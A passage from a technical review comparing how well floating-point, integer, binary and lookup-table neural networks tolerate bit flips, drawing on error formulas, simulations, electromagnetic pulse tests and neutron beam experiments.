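A neuron with $n$ inputs computes the sum $y = \sum w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ are the inputs and $w_i$ the weights. Flips in the weights change the sum to $y'$. Bacellar and colleagues calculate the expected squared error, the average of $(y'-y)^2$ over all possible patterns of flips.

In two's complement, each of a weight's $B$ bits has a place value $V_k$, which is $2^k$ for the ordinary bits and $-2^{B-1}$ for the top one. A flip adds $V_k$ to the weight if the bit was 0 and subtracts it if the bit was 1. If $b_k$ is the bit's original value, the average error from that bit is $p(1-2b_k)V_k$ and the variance is $p(1-p)V_k^2$. The place values add up to $-1$ and their squares to $(4^B-1)/3$, so for the whole weight

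$$E[\Delta w] = -p(1+2w), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta w) = p(1-p)\,\frac{4^B-1}{3}.$$

The neuron multiplies each weight's error by an input and adds the results. Flips in different weights are independent, so their variances add. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the average error:

$$E[(y'-y)^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{4^B-1}{3}\sum_i x_i^2 \;+\; p^2\left(\sum_i x_i(1+2w_i)\right)^2.$$

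For 8-bit weights, the factor $(4^B-1)/3$ is 21,845. The top bit alone contributes 16,384 of that, or three quarters.

The second term, called the bias, arises because flips on average pull a weight towards the middle of its range. It is proportional to $p^2$, so it matters little at low error rates. For a neuron with 784 inputs and a BER of $10^{-5}$, the bias term is at most about 2% of the variance term.

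### Floating-point weights

The floating-point formula has the same structure. If $\Gamma_i$ is the average value of weight $i$ after random flips and $\Omega_i$ is the average of its square, then

$$E[(y'-y)^2] = \sum_i x_i^2\,(\Omega_i - \Gamma_i^2) + \left(\sum_i x_i(\Gamma_i - w_i)\right)^2.$$

Flips affect the sign, fraction and exponent separately. Sign flips leave the size of the weight unchanged, and fraction flips change it by less than a factor of two. The exponent contributes the following factor to $\Omega_i$ in FP32, where $e$ is the stored exponent and $b_j$ are its bits:

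$$2^{2(e-127)} \prod_{j=0}^{7}\left[(1-p) + p\,2^{\,2(1-2b_j)2^j}\right].$$

Changing exponent bit $j$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by $2^{2^j}$. The factor is 2 for the lowest bit and $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, for the top bit. Nearly all trained weights are smaller than 2, so their top exponent bit is 0.

The weight 0.01 equals $1.28 \times 2^{-7}$, so its stored exponent is 120, or 01111000 in bits. Flipping different bits has very different effects:

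| Flipped bit of the FP32 weight 0.01 | New value |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | $3.4 \times 10^{36}$ |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0.16 |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | $5.4 \times 10^{-22}$ |
| Sign bit | −0.01 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.0139 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01, to within a billionth |

An INT8 weight with a scale of 1/128 stores 0.01 as the integer 1. Flipping the sign bit turns 1 into −127, which changes the real value by exactly 1, the largest change any single flip can cause in that format.

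The squared error of the FP32 weight is about $10^{73}$ times $p$, which is enormous at any realistic BER. This exaggerates the practical difference, because a weight of a million would usually ruin the output as thoroughly as a weight of $10^{36}$. The number of destructive flips is a more informative measure. In a typical FP32 weight, only one of the 32 bits can make the weight this large when it flips, and most of the others have almost no effect. A network with $N$ weights will therefore have about $Np$ weights that become this large.

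A weight between 1 and 2 instead becomes infinity or "not a number" (NaN), a special code that turns every sum it enters into NaN, when its top exponent bit flips. Bacellar and colleagues exclude these cases from their averages, so the formula omits some of the worst failures.

FP16 has five exponent bits, so a flip in the top one multiplies a weight by 65,536. The weight 0.01 becomes about 655, which is far smaller than the FP32 result but still much larger than any ordinary weight.

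### Binary weights

In a binary neural network each weight is $-1$ or $+1$, so a flip reverses its sign and always changes it by 2. The average error of a weight is $-2pw$ and the average squared error is $4p$. This gives

$$E[(y'-y)^2] = 4p(1-p)\sum_i x_i^2 + 4p^2\left(\sum_i x_i w_i\right)^2.$$

The second term means that flips shrink the sum by a factor of $1-2p$ on average. Many binary networks pass on only the sign of the sum, which this shrinking does not change. The random part of the error can change the sign, but rarely does at moderate error rates. For a neuron with 256 inputs of $\pm 1$ and a BER of $10^{-3}$, the typical error is about 1, while the typical sum is about 16 if the inputs and weights are unrelated.

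Bacellar and colleagues rank binary weights as the most fault-tolerant format, followed by plain integers, then integers with a scale and zero-point, and finally floating point. They put scaled integers below plain ones because a bit flip in a shared scale or zero-point can distort a whole layer. Plain integers were not accurate enough in their experiments, so their INT8, INT4 and INT2 networks all use scales and zero-points.

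### Fewer bits with the same range

The integer formula's variance factor falls from 21,845 for 8 bits to 85 for 4 bits and 1 for a single bit. This drop alone doesn't show that every bit removed makes a network more tolerant, because the formula measures error in integer steps, and a format with fewer bits needs larger steps to cover the same range of weights. A fair comparison has to convert the error back into real values.

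Bacellar and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows directly from their formulas. Suppose that the real-valued weights span a range $R$ from smallest to largest. A $B$-bit format divides this into $2^B-1$ steps, each of size $S = R/(2^B-1)$. Multiplying the integer variance by $S^2$, and dropping the factor $1-p$ because it is close to 1, gives

$$\mathrm{Var} \approx p\,\frac{R^2}{(2^B-1)^2}\cdot\frac{4^B-1}{3} = p R^2\,\frac{2^B+1}{3\,(2^B-1)}.$$

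| Bits per weight | Variance in integer steps, divided by $p$ | Variance per weight, in units of $pR^2$ | Average squared error per flip, in units of $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21,845 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 85 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a fixed range and BER, going from 8 bits to 4 slightly increases the error, and going down to 1 bit triples it. A shorter weight has fewer bit flips on average, but each flip changes its value by a larger fraction of the range. The large gain over FP32 therefore comes from removing the exponent, and further cuts in the number of integer bits do not reduce this error.

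*MCEL* (2026), which proposes a way to train error-tolerant quantized networks, similarly concludes that quantization limits the damage, because a flipped weight can only move to another permitted level. But fewer bits mean wider steps between levels, so reducing precision does not necessarily improve tolerance.

Khoshavi, Sargolzaei and colleagues (2020), in *Entropy-Based Modeling for Estimating Soft Errors Impact on Binarized Neural Network Inference*, injected up to 100 faults into 1-bit and 2-bit versions of an image classifier and concluded, contrary to the usual claim, that fewer bits made it more vulnerable. The average loss of accuracy was negligible, but in the worst case 100 bursts of eight bit flips cut the accuracy of the 1-bit version by 19.25%.

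Khoshavi and colleagues injected the same number of faults into both versions, although the 1-bit version had 1.6 million vulnerable bits and the 2-bit version had 3.2 million. In the same memory under the same radiation, the 1-bit version would have half as many bit flips. Their test is closer to the last column of the table than to the one before it, so it overstates the disadvantage of 1-bit weights on a real device.

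### Why binary weights can still do better

The fixed-range calculation measures errors relative to the range of the weights. A neuron's decision depends more on the size of the error relative to the neuron's normal signal. Binary weights have an advantage by this measure because every weight is at one end of the range.

For binary weights, the variance of the error is $4p$ times the average squared weight. Integer weights would have the same ratio if they used all their codes equally often. The variance of the codes would then be $(4^B-1)/12$, and the error variance of $p(4^B-1)/3$ is $4p$ times as large for any number of bits $B$.

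Trained weights are usually not spread so evenly. Most lie near zero, and a few large ones set the range. If the range is eight standard deviations wide, which is plausible for weights with a bell-shaped distribution, the error variance is about $21p$ times the signal variance for INT8 and $24p$ times for INT4. For binary weights it is $4p$ times, about a fifth of the INT8 figure.

This advantage comes from how the weights use their range, so an INT8 design can gain some of it by narrowing the range. Halving the range reduces the squared error of each bit flip to a quarter, but it also clips the largest weights, which may reduce accuracy.

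The calculation treats a binary network as if it contained nothing except binary weights, but real ones usually keep some floating-point parameters too.

### Experiments with random bit flips

Bacellar and colleagues tested their theory on four tasks based on MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark suite for low-power devices. Two tasks use small images (handwritten digits and items of clothing), one uses spoken keywords, and one is anomaly detection. The basic network was in FP32 and had one hidden layer of 256 neurons with the ReLU activation function, which passes positive sums on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. They varied one feature of this network at a time, injected random flips, and averaged about 100 trials for each error rate.

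| Feature | Versions tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | FP32, FP16, FP8, INT8, INT4, INT2, binary | FP32 and FP16 fall to chance at a BER of about $10^{-5}$; binary weights remain usable up to about $10^{-3}$ |
| Width | 64 to 1,024 hidden neurons | On digits at a BER of $10^{-5}$, accuracy drops by nearly 40% with 1,024 neurons but holds up with 64 |
| Depth | 1 to 6 layers | Deeper networks tolerate fewer flips |
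| Activation | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, step | ReLU fails first and the step function last |
| Sparsity | 0 to 99% | Networks that are at least 90% sparse do better than dense ones of equal memory size |

The collapse of the floating-point networks agrees well with a count of exploded weights. The digit classifier takes 795 KiB in FP32, or about 203,000 weights. At a BER of $10^{-5}$, about two of them will have a flipped top exponent bit on average. The speech and anomaly networks take 14 MiB each and will have about 37 such weights. The FP16 version of each network has the same number of weights, and so the same number of top exponent bits, which would explain why both formats fail at about the same BER.

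The experiments provide less evidence that using fewer integer bits makes networks more tolerant. Bacellar and colleagues report that each reduction in precision increases tolerance, but they give exact results mainly for floating-point and binary networks. The clear gap between those two does not show that INT4 networks are more tolerant than INT8 networks.

Bacellar and colleagues attribute the effect of width to the bias term, which can grow with the square of the number of inputs. That looks doubtful, because at a BER of $10^{-5}$ and with 1,024 inputs, the bias term is at most about 1% of the variance term. A simpler explanation is that the wide network has 16 times as many weights, so it will have about eight exploded weights on average, compared with 0.5 in the narrow one.

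The effect of depth has the same complication. If each extra layer also has 256 neurons, the deepest digit classifier has about 2.6 times as many weights as the shallowest, and so about 2.6 times as many flips. Some of the harm may come from the extra flips and some from errors growing between layers.

Bacellar and colleagues model that growth by assuming that each layer multiplies the squared error it receives by a gain $\lambda^2$ and adds new error $\nu$ of its own. After $L$ layers the squared error is

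$$e_L^2 = \nu\,\frac{1-\lambda^{2L}}{1-\lambda^2}.$$

With a gain of 0.5, the error after six layers is about $2\nu$, and further layers hardly change it. With a gain of 1.5, it reaches about $21\nu$ and keeps growing with each layer. A real network's gain varies from layer to layer, so the formula is more useful for showing these two types of behaviour than for predicting accuracy.

The activation results have a clearer cause: a step function limits the size of the error that reaches the next layer. Suppose a neuron's correct sum is 3 and a flip adds 100. ReLU outputs 103, so the next layer receives the whole error. A step function outputs 1 for any positive sum, so the error disappears. If the flip instead subtracts 100, the step function gives the wrong output, but the error is no larger than the difference between its two output values.

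The sparsity comparison is the fairest of the structural tests because the networks use the same amount of memory and so have the same number of bit flips. Bacellar and colleagues attribute the benefit of sparsity to having fewer active inputs, since an error in a weight affects the sum only when its input is nonzero.

### Networks made of lookup tables

Bacellar and colleagues take these design choices to the extreme with networks that have no weights. Each neuron is a small lookup table that uses $K$ input bits as an address and outputs the bit stored there. A table with six inputs has 64 entries. The outputs of one layer form the addresses for the next, and the last layer counts the votes for each class. Training sets the table entries directly, using estimates of how changing an entry would affect the final result.

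These networks are extremely small. The table below combines the published sizes for the digit classifier with the number of flips to expect at a BER of $10^{-3}$:

| Version | Size | Expected flips |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 795 KiB | about 6,500 |
| INT8 | 199 KiB | about 1,600 |
| Binary weights | 25 KiB | about 205 |
| Lookup tables | 6 KiB | about 49 |

At this BER, the accuracy of the FP32 and FP16 networks falls by roughly 62% on average, while the lookup-table networks lose almost nothing. Part of this advantage comes from their small size. The difference is even larger for spoken keywords, because the FP32 network takes 14 MiB and the lookup tables about 3 KiB. Small size is useful on a device, since a smaller memory has fewer upsets per hour, but it makes the effect of the lookup tables hard to separate from that of size.

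Bacellar and colleagues point out that a flipped entry in a table with $K$ inputs affects only one of its $2^K$ addresses. If the table has six inputs and all addresses are equally common, the flip affects one lookup in 64. A flipped weight, by contrast, affects the sum whenever its input is not zero.

However, larger tables don't reduce the error at a fixed BER. A table with 64 entries has 64 bits that can flip, but each lookup reads only one of them, and that bit is wrong with probability $p$ whatever the size of the table. The whole network's tolerance probably depends more on the final count, where a few wrong votes seldom change the winner.

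The researchers also compared lookup tables with convolutional networks at far higher error rates. The floating-point networks had fallen to chance accuracy at a BER of 1%, and the binary one did so at a slightly higher BER. The lookup-table networks lost 2% of accuracy at a BER of 10% and 8% at a BER of 20%. They reached chance only at 50%, where the stored bits no longer carry information.

Natural fault rates are rarely close to those, and even the low-voltage FPGA memory reached only about $6 \times 10^{-4}$. The results at $10^{-3}$ and below are more relevant to ordinary upsets.

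Networks with two, four or six layers recover part of their accuracy as the BER rises above 50% and approaches 100%. At 100%, every table entry is inverted, so the first layer outputs the opposite of each correct bit. The second layer then looks up the opposite address in an inverted table. Trained tables often store opposite values at opposite addresses, so the second inversion tends to cancel the first. This recovery has little practical value, but it supports the account of how errors pass through the tables.

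Lookup-table networks can also be very efficient. Bacellar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the product of circuit area and delay was up to 2,000 times smaller for these networks than for binary networks. But nobody has shown that lookup tables alone can replace large convolutional networks or transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A designer who needs either still has to choose a format for the weights.

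### Electromagnetic pulses

The ranking from simulated flips might not hold on a real memory chip. Breier, Kučerák and Hou tested this in *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) with electromagnetic pulses, which an attacker could use to corrupt a device without opening it. They loaded the weights of four image classifiers into an SRAM chip, 4 MB at a time, and fired a single 300-volt pulse at the chip. They then read back the damaged weights and ran the networks with them on an undamaged graphics processor.

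The pulse changed about 6% of the bits in FP32, FP16 and INT4, and 7.5% in INT8. Differences in accuracy therefore come mainly from the formats and not from the number of flips. The table gives accuracy on 4,096 photographs from 1,000 classes, where guessing would be right 0.1% of the time:

| Network and format | No faults | Damage near the input | Damage in the middle | Damage near the output |
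|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, FP32 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, FP16 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11, INT8 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, INT4 | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |
| ResNet-50, INT8 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| ResNet-50, INT4 | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |

The benefit of integers is clearest in the middle of VGG-11, where one very large layer takes up most of the network. In INT8, 4 MB holds about 4% of that layer. Breier and colleagues estimate that the pulse altered only about 0.6% of the layer's weights, and accuracy hardly changed. In FP32, 4 MB holds just 1% of the layer, yet the damage reduced accuracy to chance.

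About 1.3% of the FP32 weights in a damaged block became NaN, and others grew to around $10^{38}$. This agrees with the theory about exponents, but the pulse was unusually damaging to floating-point weights because it overwrote long runs of bytes with almost all ones, the exponent pattern that produces NaN. Random single flips would produce far fewer NaNs in weights smaller than 1.

INT8 also tolerated damage better than INT4, as the fixed-range calculation suggests. The comparison is not quite fair to INT4, because a 4 MB block holds twice as many 4-bit weights as 8-bit weights and so covers a larger part of the network. Neither format tolerated damage near the input, where a few early filters affect all later layers.

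### Neutron beams and circuit size

Lower precision can also help by making the circuit smaller. Libano, Rech and colleagues (2021), in *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability*, built the same digit classifier on an FPGA in FP32, FP16 and INT8, and exposed it to a neutron beam. All three versions were 95% accurate. The tests took about 64 hours and delivered as many neutrons as about three million years at sea level.

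| | FP32 | FP16 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA resources, compared with FP32 | 100% | about 60% | 36% |
| Chance that a neutron causes an output error, compared with FP32 | 100% | 78% | 28% |
| Share of output errors that change the digit | 7% | about 18% | about 15% |

Libano and colleagues attribute the drop in errors to the smaller circuit, which has fewer vulnerable configuration bits for neutrons to hit. They also state that radiation did not affect the weights. The experiment therefore supports INT8 for a different reason from the theory of Bacellar and colleagues, which concerns flips in stored weights. Smaller circuit area probably also explains the FP16 beam result from Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues.

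The benefit is smaller for errors that change the decision. Multiplying the last two rows of the table shows that INT8 had about 40% fewer critical errors than FP32, while FP16 had about twice as many. Most errors in the FP32 version were tiny. Ignoring differences of up to 1% in the output numbers would have reduced its count of tolerable errors by 43%, compared with 8% for FP16 and 0% for INT8.

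Libano and colleagues also report that INT8 completed over six times as many runs between errors as FP32. This figure reflects both the circuit's smaller size and its higher speed, because a faster circuit finishes more runs before the next neutron causes an error. It is relevant to a device that runs continuously. For a camera that classifies ten images a second, finishing early doesn't reduce errors, because a neutron can still corrupt the configuration memory while the circuit waits, and every upset in the experiment persisted when the researchers ran the image again. Such a camera would have about 3.6 times as many errors per hour with FP32 as with INT8.

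The same distinction matters even more for parallelism, the number of calculations a circuit performs at once. On a newer FPGA, Libano and colleagues compared an INT8 design that had one processing element per layer with one that performed all of a layer's calculations at once. The parallel design used 130 times the resources and was 133 times as likely to have an error, but it ran over 1,000 times faster, so it completed over seven times as many runs between errors. Libano and colleagues recommend as much parallelism as possible, but at a fixed number of images per second, the parallel design would have 133 times as many errors per hour.

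The chip had a larger effect than the format. Libano and colleagues tested the same INT8 circuit on both FPGAs, and the older 28-nanometre one was about ten times as sensitive as the newer 16-nanometre one.

Breier and colleagues summarize an earlier beam test of one-bit weights by Libano and colleagues. The binary version of a digit classifier had 39% fewer output errors than the FP32 version, but its errors were about 12% more likely to change the predicted digit. This resembles the INT8 result, with fewer errors overall but a larger share that matter.

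Low precision does much less to prevent crashes, because the control logic stays about the same size when the arithmetic shrinks. Crashes made up only 10 to 20% of the events in Libano and colleagues' comparison of formats. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Error Tolerant Convolutional Neural Networks on FPGAs With Ensemble Learning*, explain that the designs in that comparison gave each layer its own hardware. Many newer accelerators run instructions on shared hardware and use more of the circuit for control and data movement, so they are more likely to crash. INT8 would probably prevent a smaller share of all failures there.

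More recent beam data do not settle how much the format matters on these accelerators. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) reports a proton test of a compiled image classifier, ResNet-20, on an FPGA board. The researchers used a single configuration and ten fixed images and did not record the network's intermediate values, so they could not compare networks or trace how the two output errors they observed arose.

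## The case that quantized networks remain fragile

Several research groups dispute that quantization makes a network robust. They accept that removing the exponent removes the largest errors. But a short integer has few bits that can flip harmlessly, and a quantized layer depends on a scale and a zero-point, so corrupting either one damages every weight at once. Experiments on real and simulated hardware have also shown that a single fault can ruin an INT8 network.

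### Fewer harmless bits

Most bit flips in an FP32 weight barely change its value. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, an FP32 weight of 0.01 changes by more than a tenth of that range only when its top exponent bit flips. In an INT8 weight, flipping any of the top three bits causes a change that large, because those bits shift the value by 128, 64 and 32 steps out of 255.

| Format | Bits per weight | Bits whose flip moves the weight by more than a tenth of the range | Share of all bits |
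|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (weight of 0.01) | 32 | 1 | 3% |
| INT8 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| INT4 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Binary | 1 | 1 | 100% |

At the same bit error rate, an INT8 weight therefore has a substantial error three times as often as this FP32 weight, although the FP32 error is usually large enough to ruin the output. Moderate errors matter most in a network with little margin. *On the resilience of INT8 Quantized Neural Networks on Low-Power RISC-V Devices* (Porsia, Perlo and colleagues, 2025) cites a simulation in which single flips in 8-bit activations had a negligible effect, but flips in 4-bit activations reduced reliability by around 10%.

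The neutron-beam tests by Libano and colleagues fit this pattern, since output errors were rarer in INT8 than in FP32 but about twice as likely to change the predicted digit. INT8 still had fewer of these critical errors overall. It is less clear whether binary weights do as well. In the earlier beam test, the binary network had 39% fewer errors than the FP32 one, but Breier and colleagues do not make clear whether the 12% rise in the share of errors that were critical is relative or in percentage points. The binary network had about a third fewer critical errors than the FP32 one if the rise is relative, but about 65% more if it is in percentage points and the FP32 share was 7%, as in the later INT8 test.

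### Corrupted scales and zero-points

In a layer with one scale $S$ and one zero-point $Z$, each neuron computes $y = S\sum x_i(w_i - Z)$. Bacellar and colleagues derive what happens when flips change the weights to $w'_i$, the scale to $S'$ and the zero-point to $Z'$:

$$y' = S'\sum_i x_i(w'_i - Z'), \qquad \mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_i x_i(w'_i - Z')\right) = \sum_i x_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w'_i) + \left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}(Z').$$

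An error in the zero-point shifts every weight by the same amount, so its effects add up, whereas errors in separate weights are independent and partly cancel. In a neuron with 256 inputs, all equal to 1, flipping the top bit of one weight changes the sum by 128 steps. Flipping the top bit of the zero-point changes the sum by 32,768 steps, and does the same in every other neuron of the layer.

Quantization removes the exponent from the weights, but an FP32 scale still has one, and a corrupted scale multiplies the whole sum. If the scale is 0.005, a flip in its top exponent bit turns it into about $1.7 \times 10^{36}$, and a flip in the exponent bit worth 64 turns it into about $2.7 \times 10^{-22}$, which is effectively zero.

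Errors in the scale or zero-point do less harm in the last layer. A wrong zero-point adds the same amount to every class's score, and a wrong but positive scale multiplies every score by the same factor, so the highest score usually stays the highest unless biases or clipping change the order. In earlier layers, the device has to convert the sums back to 8 bits, and a wrong scale makes most of them clip to the ends of the range or round to zero.

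*One Flip Away from Chaos* (Gongye and Fei, 2024) tested corrupted scaling factors separately, which Bacellar and colleagues did not do. In its example, the device divides a layer's sums by an 8-bit scaling factor of 134, or 10000110 in binary. Flipping the top bit changes 134 to 6, which makes the results 22 times too large. Most of them then land on one of the two extreme codes, and the information per value drops from 4.9 to 2.0 bits.

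Gongye and Fei flipped the top bit of each layer's scaling factor, one layer at a time, in an INT8 version of ResNet-18. Before the flips, the network sorted photographs into 1,000 classes with 72.2% accuracy. More than half of the single flips reduced its accuracy to the level of random guessing. In the larger ResNet-50, 35% of the flips had this effect. Layers near the input were the most sensitive. Layers with a residual connection, a path that carries data around a layer, were less sensitive because some information bypassed the damage.

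A random flip rarely hits such a value. In a layer with $n$ weights of $B_w$ bits, a scale of $B_S$ bits and a zero-point of $B_Z$ bits, the chance that a given flip lands on the scale or zero-point is

$$\frac{B_S + B_Z}{nB_w + B_S + B_Z} = \frac{32 + 8}{100{,}000 \times 8 + 32 + 8} \approx 0.005\%$$

for 100,000 INT8 weights, or one flip in about 20,000. At a BER of $10^{-5}$, this layer has eight flips on average, and the chance that any of them hits the scale or zero-point is 0.04%. Even then, the flip may land in a low fraction bit of the scale and change almost nothing.

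The chance that a bit flip hits a scale or zero-point depends on the size of the layer and on how many weights share a scale. In the 840-weight network from the SPINE experiment, a scale and zero-point for each of the two layers would take up 1.2% of the bits. If a 100,000-weight layer has 100 channels, each with its own scale and zero-point, these values take up 0.5% of the bits, so one flip in 200 hits them and damages only one channel.

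Clustered faults raise the risk further, especially if the shared values are stored together. In a file that Gongye and Fei examined, the scales of two layers and the input's scale and zero-point occupied 20 consecutive bytes, so a single burst of faults could hit several of them.

### Floating-point numbers in binary networks

To recover accuracy, designers of binary networks usually keep FP32 numbers in the first and last layers, in the activation functions and in batch normalization, a step that shifts and rescales each channel. Ghavami, Shahidzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *ZOBNN*, found that binary networks are highly sensitive to bit flips in these numbers. However, Bacellar and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that binary networks tolerate faults well.

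Ghavami and colleagues injected bit flips into one kind of layer at a time in FracBNN, a binary image classifier. Accuracy fell least when the flips were in the binary convolution layers, although those layers took up the most memory. Accuracy began to fall at lower error rates when the flips were in the layers that still used FP32.

FracBNN is nominally a binary network, but it still stores many numbers in FP32. Storing them in 16 bits instead of 32 shrinks the CIFAR-10 version, which has ten classes, by 13.4% and the 1,000-class version by 27.2%. Since this change halves the memory those numbers use, they must take up about 27% of the first version's memory and 54% of the second's. One in 32 of their bits is a top exponent bit, so a random flip hits such a bit roughly 0.8% of the time in the CIFAR-10 version and 1.7% in the 1,000-class version. That is hundreds of times as often as a flip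 hits the scale or zero-point of a large INT8 layer.

FracBNN's remaining FP32 numbers probably explain why it failed at a much lower BER than the binary weights Bacellar and colleagues tested, which stayed usable up to about $10^{-3}$. Their binary digit classifier takes 25 KiB for about 203,000 one-bit weights, which leaves room for hardly any FP32 numbers.

As a remedy, Ghavami and colleagues store the remaining numbers as integers too, with a single step size set by the largest of them. Ordinary quantization would add conversion steps between layers, and the scales stored for these steps would be new weak points. ZOBNN avoids these conversions by absorbing the step size into constants that the layers already use, or by leaving it out where it cannot affect the result. At the output, for example, dividing every class's score by the same number does not change which score is highest.

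| Network on CIFAR-10 | BER | Accuracy, original binary network | Accuracy with 16-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FracBNN | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 54% | 78% |
| FracBNN | $10^{-4}$ | 34% | over 58% |
| DoReFa-Net | $10^{-4}$ | under 48% | over 78% |

Without faults, the original FracBNN is 89.1% accurate and DoReFa-Net is 93% accurate. The equivalent floating-point networks gave random outputs at the error rates in the table. Ghavami and colleagues repeated each simulation 500 times and found that the remedy hardly changed FracBNN's median accuracy. The average rose because fewer runs had very low accuracy, as one would expect if rare faults in an exponent had caused much of the loss.

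The remedy added no running time. FracBNN took 3.45 ms per image on a laptop processor, compared with 3.46 ms for the floating-point network and 4.72 ms with ordinary 16-bit quantization. But the shared step size limits how few bits the integers can have. Without faults, eight bits gave 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the 1,000-class version needed 12 bits to reach 71.3% and was no more accurate than chance with eight. All the fault results come from simulated memory flips, so they do not cover faults in the arithmetic circuits.

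### Flipping every bit of a compiled model

The weights are only part of what a device loads. Gongye and Fei trained a small INT8 digit classifier with 93.12% accuracy and compiled it for the DPU, AMD's neural-network accelerator for its FPGAs. The compiled file was 5.8 KB, or about 47,000 bits. They flipped one bit at a time, loaded the damaged file onto a real board and ran 10,000 test images. A second computer monitored the board and reset it whenever it froze.

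| Result | Share of single-bit flips |
|---|---|
| Accuracy unchanged | 63.9% |
| Accuracy falls by less than a fifth | 14.9% |
| Program aborts | 8.7% |
| Whole system locks up | 8.1% |
| Accuracy falls by a fifth or more | 4.5% |

Gongye and Fei call a bit a single point of failure if flipping it has one of the last three results. Such bits make up 21.3% of the file by this count, although the paper's abstract gives about 25%. Only 0.33% of the bits in the weights and biases are single points of failure, compared with 22 to 35% of the bits in each layer's instructions, which on the DPU include the scaling factors. The most damaging flips in the weights and biases affected the top two bits of the output layer's biases, and the worst of these cut accuracy to 46.28%.

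Gongye and Fei repeated the test on a desktop processor with the same network in TorchScript, a format for running trained PyTorch networks without Python. 40% of bit flips aborted the program, but only 0.1% severely reduced accuracy. TorchScript stores the network's structure as high-level code, and almost any damage to that code stops the program from running.

These percentages are hard to apply to other devices. Weights and biases filled only about a tenth of the DPU file, but would probably fill far more of it for a network with millions of weights. Gongye and Fei also tried a 10.1 KB model and found similar proportions within each region, but that model is still tiny. By their figures, about half of the single points of failure lay in tables of names and symbols. Software presumably reads these tables only while loading the model, so a bit flip there would be fatal in a stored file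 but probably harmless once the network is running.

Gongye and Fei conclude that quantized networks are at least as susceptible to bit flips as floating-point ones. Their experiments do not support this comparison, because they did not include a floating-point network. In an earlier study they cite, flipping the top exponent bit in floating-point networks caused severe damage for nearly half of the weights. Those bits make up about 1.5% of all weight bits, compared with 0.33% in the INT8 file. This suggests that INT8 weights are less susceptible, but the comparison is rough because the networks and the definitions of severe damage differ. Gongye and Fei do show that testing only the weights misses nearly all the single points of failure in a small compiled model.

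### Permanent faults

Permanent faults produce larger losses. In *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators*, Gambardella, Kappauf and colleagues (2019) tested networks with 1-bit and 2-bit numbers on an FPGA, using the FINN accelerator design. They forced all the outputs of one channel to a constant, ran the full 10,000-image test set, and repeated this for each channel and each possible constant.

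| Bits per weight / activation | Accuracy without faults | Accuracy with the worst stuck channel | Channels that can cost more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 79.22% | 73.01% | 221 of 640 |
| 1 / 2 | 82.66% | 71.85% | 350 of 640 |
| 2 / 2 | 84.29% | 74.18% | 328 of 640 |

The table covers a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and the last column counts channels in its first five layers. A fully connected network trained on handwritten digits lost at most 0.09 points. The difference makes sense because a stuck neuron in a fully connected layer corrupts one number, while a stuck channel in a convolutional layer corrupts a value at every position in the image.

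A single broken processing element can do even more damage if it computes several channels in turn. When two first-layer channels shared a stuck element, the fully binary network's accuracy fell to as low as 66.86%, depending on the pair of channels.

Gambardella and colleagues conclude that quantized convolutional networks are "by far not as robust to faults as commonly believed". This is a fair warning about worst cases, but most stuck channels did much less harm than the worst one, and a few raised accuracy slightly. Several bits may also have to fail at once for a multi-bit channel to stick at a wrong value. The fully binary version had both the smallest worst-case loss and the fewest damaging channels, so the results don't show that fewer bits make a network more fragile.

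Porsia and colleagues studied a defect with a much wider reach, a wire stuck at 0 or 1 in the 32-bit integer multiplier of a low-power RISC-V processor. They simulated the multiplier gate by gate and tested a random 1,174 of its 3,216 possible faults of this kind, one at a time. Simulating every multiplication in a network this way would have been far too slow, so for each fault they computed all 65,536 possible products of two 8-bit numbers once and stored them in a table. A graphics processor could then look up the faulty products, taking 7 to 8 ms per image.

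Four INT8 networks were tested on 2,000 images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, MobileNet's accuracy fell from 91.60% to an average of 17.89%, and ResNet-18's fell from 92.80% to 20.79%. On German traffic signs, their accuracy fell to 24.01% and 26.29%, respectively. The average loss on CIFAR-10, including versions with unsigned 8-bit numbers, was 72.7 percentage points.

Almost every fault either reduced accuracy slightly or left the network no more accurate than chance, a split that the average doesn't show. If chance accuracy is 10%, MobileNet's average implies that roughly nine faults in ten reduced it to that level.

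This is strong evidence that short weights cannot compensate for a broken multiplier, but the set-up is about as severe as possible. The processor has a single multiplier, so every product in every convolution passes through the same defect. In an accelerator with hundreds of multipliers, one broken unit would corrupt a smaller part of the calculation. A processor with such a defect might also miscalculate elsewhere and crash before it classified anything. The simulation could not show this because it applied the fault only to convolutions. The experiment also had no floating-point version, so it cannot show whether quantization reduced or increased the damage.

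### More significant bits are not always more damaging

Engineers who want to protect only part of each weight usually start with the top bits. The usual reason is that flips in high-order and sign bits generally change the value more and so reduce accuracy more, as explained in *RAPID-DNN* (2026), which proposes a way to divide a network between processors for reliability. In *PrioriFI*, Weng, Meza and colleagues (2025) found many exceptions to this pattern in small networks for edge devices, including a network that compresses data inside a particle detector at CERN.

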